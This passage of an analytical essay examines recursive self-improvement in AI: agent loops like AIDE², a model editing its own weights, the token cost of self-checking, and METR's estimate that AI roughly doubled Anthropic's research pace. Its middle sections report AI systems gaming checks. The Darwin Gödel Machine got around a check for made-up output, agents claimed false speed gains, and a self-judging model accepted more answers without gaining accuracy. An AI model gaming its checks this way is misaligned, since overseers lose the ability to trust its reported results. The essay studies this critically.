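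*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for machine learning and optimisation tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent's grade is its average score on data it cannot see. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, so a better grade has to come from using the budget better.

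The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The outer agent made 99 proposals, and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The number of acceptances is weak evidence, since 99 useless proposals would yield about four by chance. Two further runs accepted only two and four proposals. The timing is stronger evidence, because most chance acceptances come early, before the score to beat has risen much. After the 28th proposal, chance alone would produce about one more acceptance, but the main run had four.

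The best evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes. The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four, and matched or beat the production agent. One benchmark involved a weather-forecasting model, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. But progress was uneven, and an agent from the middle of the run beat the final one on two of the four.

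The accepted changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far, while the final agent divided its effort among five strategies. The final agent also read short summaries instead of the full history of its work, which made a typical prompt between 7 and 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. Some of the new code was useless. One rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed a choice in the benchmark runs.

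None of this shows that the system got better at rewriting itself, because the improved agents did not do the rewriting. In what Srikanth and colleagues call recursive self-improvement, Weco's production agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed the changes throughout the main run, and each accepted agent became the code it rewrote next.

They then ran a swap test, which they call the **ignition test**. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it work on improving itself in three runs of 50 steps. In three other runs of the same length, the production agent worked on improving it instead. The average final grade was 0.780 when the agent improved itself and 0.782 when the production agent improved it. The self-improvement runs got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, while the production agent's runs took about 40.

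Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive about which agent is the better improver. Three runs per agent are too few given the noise, and the researchers say a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive. The test also set a high standard by comparing the new agent with a production agent that reflected two years of human engineering. It did not include the agent the run started from, so the loop may have turned a poor rewriter into one about as good as the production agent.

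### A model that edits its own weights

The systems so far change only the scaffold around a model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights directly, without training, a method they call self-rewriting.

In each session, the model sees its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. It can write code that reads and changes its weights, and it can run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or to inspect its **hidden states**, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. One kind of edit uses the formula

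W_new = W − α u uᵀ W

Here W is a table of weights, u is a direction in the hidden states, and α is the fraction of the table's output along that direction to remove. In one session, the model compared 20 finished answers with 20 that ran past the length limit. It used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as u, and removed 5% of the output along u from two tables in the eighth layer. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

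Under a second set of rules, the model also had to check its edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to submit it. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew from the other five. Two of the three edits clearly helped, by 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems.

The edit that gained 6.6 points added 0.5 to one type of weight in every layer of a certain kind. The model found the edit by examining itself, but the change amounts to choosing one number, much as a tuner would. It mainly helped the model finish its answers. The original model often repeated a sentence until it ran out of space. On one session's practice problems, 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit, and 96% of those it finished were correct. The edit therefore helped the model make better use of mathematical ability it already had.

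In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the model with noise, so that the copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. The undamaged model found the damaged table of weights and limited its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair also worked on questions about images, although the model had tested it only on text. The diagnosis is impressive, but the repair recovered lost ability rather than adding new ability.

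The eight sessions do not form a recursive loop, because each one began with the original weights and an edited model never made the next edit. The model in use became more accurate over the sessions because later edits replaced earlier ones, but the improver stayed the same. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to let an edited model run the next session.

### What ends the gains

A scaffold can help a frozen model use its abilities, but it cannot add knowledge or skills that the model lacks and has no way to look up or work out. The AIDE² results are consistent with this limit. The main run ended at a grade of 0.778, and the two sides of the ignition test averaged 0.780 and 0.782. These grades may be close to the best that the research agent's model, Gemini 3 Flash, can achieve on those tasks with those budgets. If so, a better improver could only reach them faster, as the self-improved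 agent may have done. The learned optimisers that trained themselves had the same kind of limit.

A loop can also raise its score without getting better at the intended task. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* describes a model that judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task. Huxiu's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an overview in Chinese, reports that when the Darwin Gödel Machine had the goal of reducing made-up output, it sometimes got around the check for it.

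Hidden scores reduce this problem. Srikanth and colleagues asked their agents to speed up low-level code, then checked whether the code was still faster as part of a real training program. The starting agent produced false gains in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent still did so in 32%. The drop is encouraging because the loop had never selected for honesty on this task.

### The cost of checking

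To learn whether a change helps, a system usually has to run the changed agent on many tasks. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this overhead by counting the tokens that each of two language models read and wrote on two sequences of tasks, one of software projects and one of command-line work. The "tax" is every token a system uses to improve itself rather than to do the tasks.

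They compared three elaborate methods with an agent that never changes and with a very simple alternative. After every four tasks, the simple method uses recent failures to revise a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the agent reads before later tasks. The method never tests whether the new note is better than the old one.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens | Share of the tax spent on checking |
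|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | |
| Simple note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0% |
| Meta-Harness, which rewrites the scaffold | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill, which builds a library of skills | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI, which limits changes that suit only one test | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |

In every setting, the elaborate methods used more tokens on improving themselves than on doing the tasks. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest skills it already had, and 182 million to do the tasks.

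The accuracy figures are less certain than the token counts. On one sequence, the simple note beat Meta-Harness by a single task out of 89. The sequences were also short, and an improvement that takes many tokens to develop can save more than it took if an agent uses it for long enough. On the same sequence, Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the simple note to do the tasks, but it had used 578 million on improvement. The saving would make up for that after about 1,700 tasks, provided that it lasted and Meta-Harness made no further changes.

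The effort spent on checking weakens the feedback in a loop. If checking takes 75% of the effort, a system that proposes changes effortlessly can reduce the effort per round by at most 25%. If checking takes 93.6%, the limit is about 6%. A better improver can exceed this limit only if more of its proposals succeed, so that it needs fewer checks, or if it finds a way to check them with less effort.

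In the weight-editing experiments, for example, each test was slow when the model could write long answers, so it ran only a few and withdrew its edit. With a lower limit on answer length, it ran many more tests and found an edit that worked.

### Transfer to new tasks

Checking changes on a few familiar tasks takes less work, but it brings back a problem from architecture search, where a design suited the text used to find it and did worse on other text. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, RRSI checked its changes on tasks it had already done. Over one whole sequence of tasks, each new when its result counted, it solved 61.8%, compared with 66.3% for the unchanged agent.

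He tested this directly by having small language models revise their own instructions. Relevant feedback could help a model fix the failure it had just seen, but the fix did not reliably improve its results on new questions. Some revisions made results worse because they rewrote a line about the length and format of answers while fixing something else. The clearest gains came when many failures shared one cause that the model could identify and fix.

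AIDE² transferred better, perhaps because its developers selected changes on several kinds of task and used hidden scores. Many studies cannot show whether their gains transfer. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to select the changes, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the results independently.

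### Would a stronger model remove the limit?

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that the model need not stay fixed. Laboratories regularly release better models, and each could allow the scaffold around it to improve further.

Some evidence suggests that self-modification needs a capable model. The Self-Taught Optimizer worked with GPT-4 and failed with weaker models. Fan and colleagues asked four models from one family to edit their own weights. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 4 billion damaged itself in tests and withdrew. The model with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest improved itself. It chose edits by measuring its hidden states, while the two middle models added random noise to their weights. This suggests a threshold below which self-editing does more harm than good, although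 each of the smaller models had only one session.

A more expensive model is not always better for the loop, though. While preparing AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat costlier models on the selection tasks, because each task had a fixed budget. A stronger model can also make every check more expensive, and it does not by itself make a misleading score reliable.

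The reply also relies on improvements made outside the loop. People trained GPT-4 and the 27-billion-weight model with more data and chips, and the self-modifying systems contributed nothing to that training. A stronger model would count as feedback only if the rewritten agents sped up the research that produces it, and none of these experiments measured whether they could.

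## Is AI now speeding up AI development inside the laboratories?

An agent that rewrites its own code completes the self-improvement loop only if it helps a laboratory build a stronger model sooner, and only the laboratories have the records that would show this. People often treat three claims as one: that AI does part of the research, that this help has made models improve faster than they otherwise would have, and that the pace now keeps rising by itself because each model speeds up work on the next. Each claim can be true without the next. AI could write much of a company's code without shortening the time the company takes to build a better model. A company could also double its pace with AI's help and then stay at the new pace.

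### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged (added to its shared software) in May. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still typed as much as they did in 2024, their own code would be an eighth of the total and Claude's would be about 88%. Claude's high share therefore means that a great deal of code has been added to what people write, not that people work less. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

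In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend until Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to hand over. Any work it could not speed up would then limit overall progress, however fast Claude's share had grown.

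On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, a fixed threshold in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a model that can do AI research better than people can, or development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A High rating therefore doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

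Companies also survey their staff. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research, an objection that looks stronger now than it did in May.

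None of these measures is precise, and the companies produced all of them. But they all indicate that AI does a large part of the work, and the sceptics of 2026 mostly argue about what that work achieves.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a possible reason why AI seemed more useful than it was. When METR ran an agent by itself on a few of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

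That slowdown came from a trial of early-2025 tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI seems to speed developers up, but by then the trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted its help with, so the trial missed many of the cases in which AI saved the most time. The slowdown is out of date, but the gap of about 39 percentage points between the perceived and measured effects of AI is still a reason to distrust surveys. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and METR's *Featured Research* page notes reasons to doubt gains of that size.

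Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

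Even if the figure of 12 were right, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out how large a gain in labour it would take to double the pace of improvement. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and saw none of the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps.

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Where software used to supply half of the progress, it has to advance three times as fast for the total to double. Where it supplied two-thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast.
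2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and each can partly replace the other, multiplying labour by 4 doubles software progress and multiplying it by 9 triples it.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace.

Cotra arrives at a speedup of roughly tenfold and calls the figure very uncertain. A tenfold speedup means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. This is a bigger change than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

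The table applies the first two steps in order to show how a large gain in one person's productivity becomes a smaller gain in the model. It assumes that software used to supply half of all progress, and it doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find.

| Researchers' work multiplied by | Overall pace if labour has half the weight in research | Overall pace if labour has a third |
|---|---|---|
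| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

With a weight of one third, close to the share of researchers' pay in the cost of leading models, doubling the overall pace would take a 27-fold gain in labour. The gains reported in the polls could therefore double the pace under one plausible assumption but fall well short under another. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how researchers use the gain. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. But experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for training runs, and they may all fail.

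### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Finding out whether the pace has changed requires measuring the models instead of the researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside attempt to do this with a company's private data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

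The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An ordinary average of benchmark scores would not work over several years, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Epoch's method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. It then chooses all these numbers together so that they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible through the formula

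expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model 10 points stronger should score 73%, and one 30 points stronger should score 95%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. It works less well near the top of a benchmark. In this example, going from 30 points above the difficulty to 40 raises the score by only three percentage points, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the capability estimate. This is a concern here because scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to full marks.

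"Twice as fast" is also a bigger change on this scale than it sounds. A fixed gain on the public index corresponds to multiplying training compute by a fixed factor, so a steady climb already corresponds to exponential growth in compute. If a year's progress used to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, doubling the pace makes it equivalent to a hundredfold increase.

METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its most recent data came from three models that Anthropic never released, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that without these models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. He also gives the figures that Anthropic had published for two other models in their system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release).

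| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, the same with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
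| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The rows are not independent, because they come largely from the same kind of index and several of the same models. The 95% interval also understates the uncertainty, because according to Brinsa it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that assumption gives the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So the index makes some acceleration likely but does not establish a doubling. METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence that only its staff have seen, and the team was not unanimous.

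METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers and does not choose between them. The scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low before October 2025, in which case part of the later rise is not real. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including them makes the comparison worse.

METR did not expect this result. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Because METR's conclusion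 went against what several informed people expected, wishful reading of the data is less of a worry.

### A line that Anthropic drew for itself

Whether the true figure is 1.7 or 2.1 matters mainly because Anthropic has made 2 a threshold. As Cotra explains, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate that it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic crosses this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

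In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also said that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said that these models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

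In early November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The answer depends partly on the comparison period. Anthropic's rule compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR uses the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster than that average for a sustained period before AI helped much, the same progress would come out below 2 under Anthropic's rule.

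Outsiders cannot do much to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions relied on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He said he had reached many of the same conclusions and agreed that AI makes the company's research faster, but found the size of the effect hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's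 own analysis, including where the company stands against its policy.

Anthropic had reasons to prefer a high figure, because fast progress appeals to investors, and reasons to prefer a low one, because crossing the threshold brings obligations and alarm. METR had possible conflicts of interest too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. But Anthropic had no say over METR's conclusions, and the redactions could not have changed a finding of no acceleration into a finding of a doubling.

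### What caused the speed-up?

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, did not speed up. As of October 2026, it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it from there to 2 times. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. One of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

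METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when the pace first rose in late 2025. Rodriguez explains the case that AI has since become the main cause. The argument is that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted. This works well against one-time causes but less well against causes whose effects build over a year or two, and early in 2026 two writers had proposed causes that might act that slowly.

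One of these involves reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, examined METR's **time horizon**, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A company that starts with little compute in reinforcement learning can multiply that amount quickly for a while without increasing its total compute any faster. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR could look for a shift toward reinforcement learning in Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training, but its readers don't have those figures.

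The other proposed cause is model size. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Such a jump in size would bring future progress forward once, and progress could not continue at the same rate. Todd thought this more plausible than a feedback loop in which Anthropic's researchers had become three times as fast, though he could not rule that out. METR's newer data count against a single jump, because the unreleased models that followed stayed on the steeper trend.

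The attribution to AI therefore rests on staff reports, evidence that Anthropic has redacted, and ruling out other explanations. The staff reports have the weakness that METR itself demonstrated in 2025. AI's true share of the speedup could plausibly be half instead of four-fifths, but even then AI would have raised the pace from about 1.5 times the old rate to 2 times.

### The view from outside Anthropic

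If AI has sped up research across the industry, public measurements should eventually show it, but so far they show little sign of it. The top score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. Epoch gives the trend since September 2024 as 14 points a year. If the top score had started rising at twice that rate in October 2025, it would have been near 178 when Astra came out.

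This does not directly contradict METR. The public index follows whichever company is ahead and includes models only after release. Anthropic's best models of the summer were for internal use. A company can speed up while the index stays on trend if it was previously behind or if it now waits longer to release its newest models.

Some of Anthropic's speed-up could be a delayed version of what other companies had already been through. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures and dates it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. METR lists an unusually slow early rate among the reasons why it might be overestimating the acceleration, and the 1.4 for all developers is about what one would expect if a delay explained part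 of Anthropic's speed-up.

Ramez Naam makes a more fundamental objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is much messier. In November 2026 he cited data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* forecast had predicted. In September he had described OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks as flat. He thinks the gap between forecasts and practice is widening every month.

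His evidence is better than another benchmark because it comes from inside working laboratories. But it hardly covers Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed data. It also measures how much AI can do alone, whereas METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that fails at long tasks can still save a researcher many hours on short ones, so research could speed up even if the amount AI can do alone grows slowly.

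But Naam is right that good scores on tidy tasks do not carry over automatically. METR found in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in one version of SWE-bench. METR then tested models on much longer tasks, and on some that require judgment, and published the results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; summarised in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised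 by the failures.

Designing a useful test is a normal part of AI research, so this weakness affects the work that matters for self-improvement. It is consistent with what experts found when Kirgis and colleagues had them judge the two papers by AI agents. METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown a doubled pace on tasks that are not well specified.

Even so, AI has most likely sped up AI development at Anthropic by a meaningful amount. The index supports this under nearly every analysis choice, METR's staff changed their minds after seeing the private evidence, and Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. The size of the speedup is much less certain, and the case for other laboratories is weaker still, because nobody from outside has examined them in the same way.

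### Does the pace now rise by itself?

Cotra's most alarming extrapolation, given in the subtitle, is that acceleration, if it compounds, "implies superintelligence within a year". A crude calculation shows how one can arrive at such a date. Suppose that Anthropic made two years of ordinary progress in the past year, and that its speed doubles after every two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth would take six months, the following two three months, and the two after that six weeks. However many of these periods are added together, the total stays under a year.

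Suppose instead that each stretch of progress brings half as many doublings of speed as the one before: one doubling, then half a doubling, then a quarter. The pace then levels off at four times the original rate. This is the chain of gains with k = 0.5 again, and a record of one doubling fits it as well as it fits the explosion.

There are a few hints that the pace is still rising. METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have increased again recently. The staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled within months, though this may be weak evidence. Cotra's third step also implies that AI's contribution grew during the year, since a fixed amount of help would have produced less and less progress as the easy ideas ran out. This last point is the strongest, but it assumes that the speed-up held steady all year and that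 AI caused most of it.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It has little confidence in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. The details are redacted.

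The main reason for doubt is the work that people at Anthropic still do. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". As long as people choose the experiments and interpret the results, their time limits how much the next model can add. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in the summer that the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, and their figure for Anthropic's staff was a fourfold gain. If the true gain were twelvefold, their estimate would be much closer to the point where the feedback sustains itself, but the twelvefold figure comes from an emoji poll.
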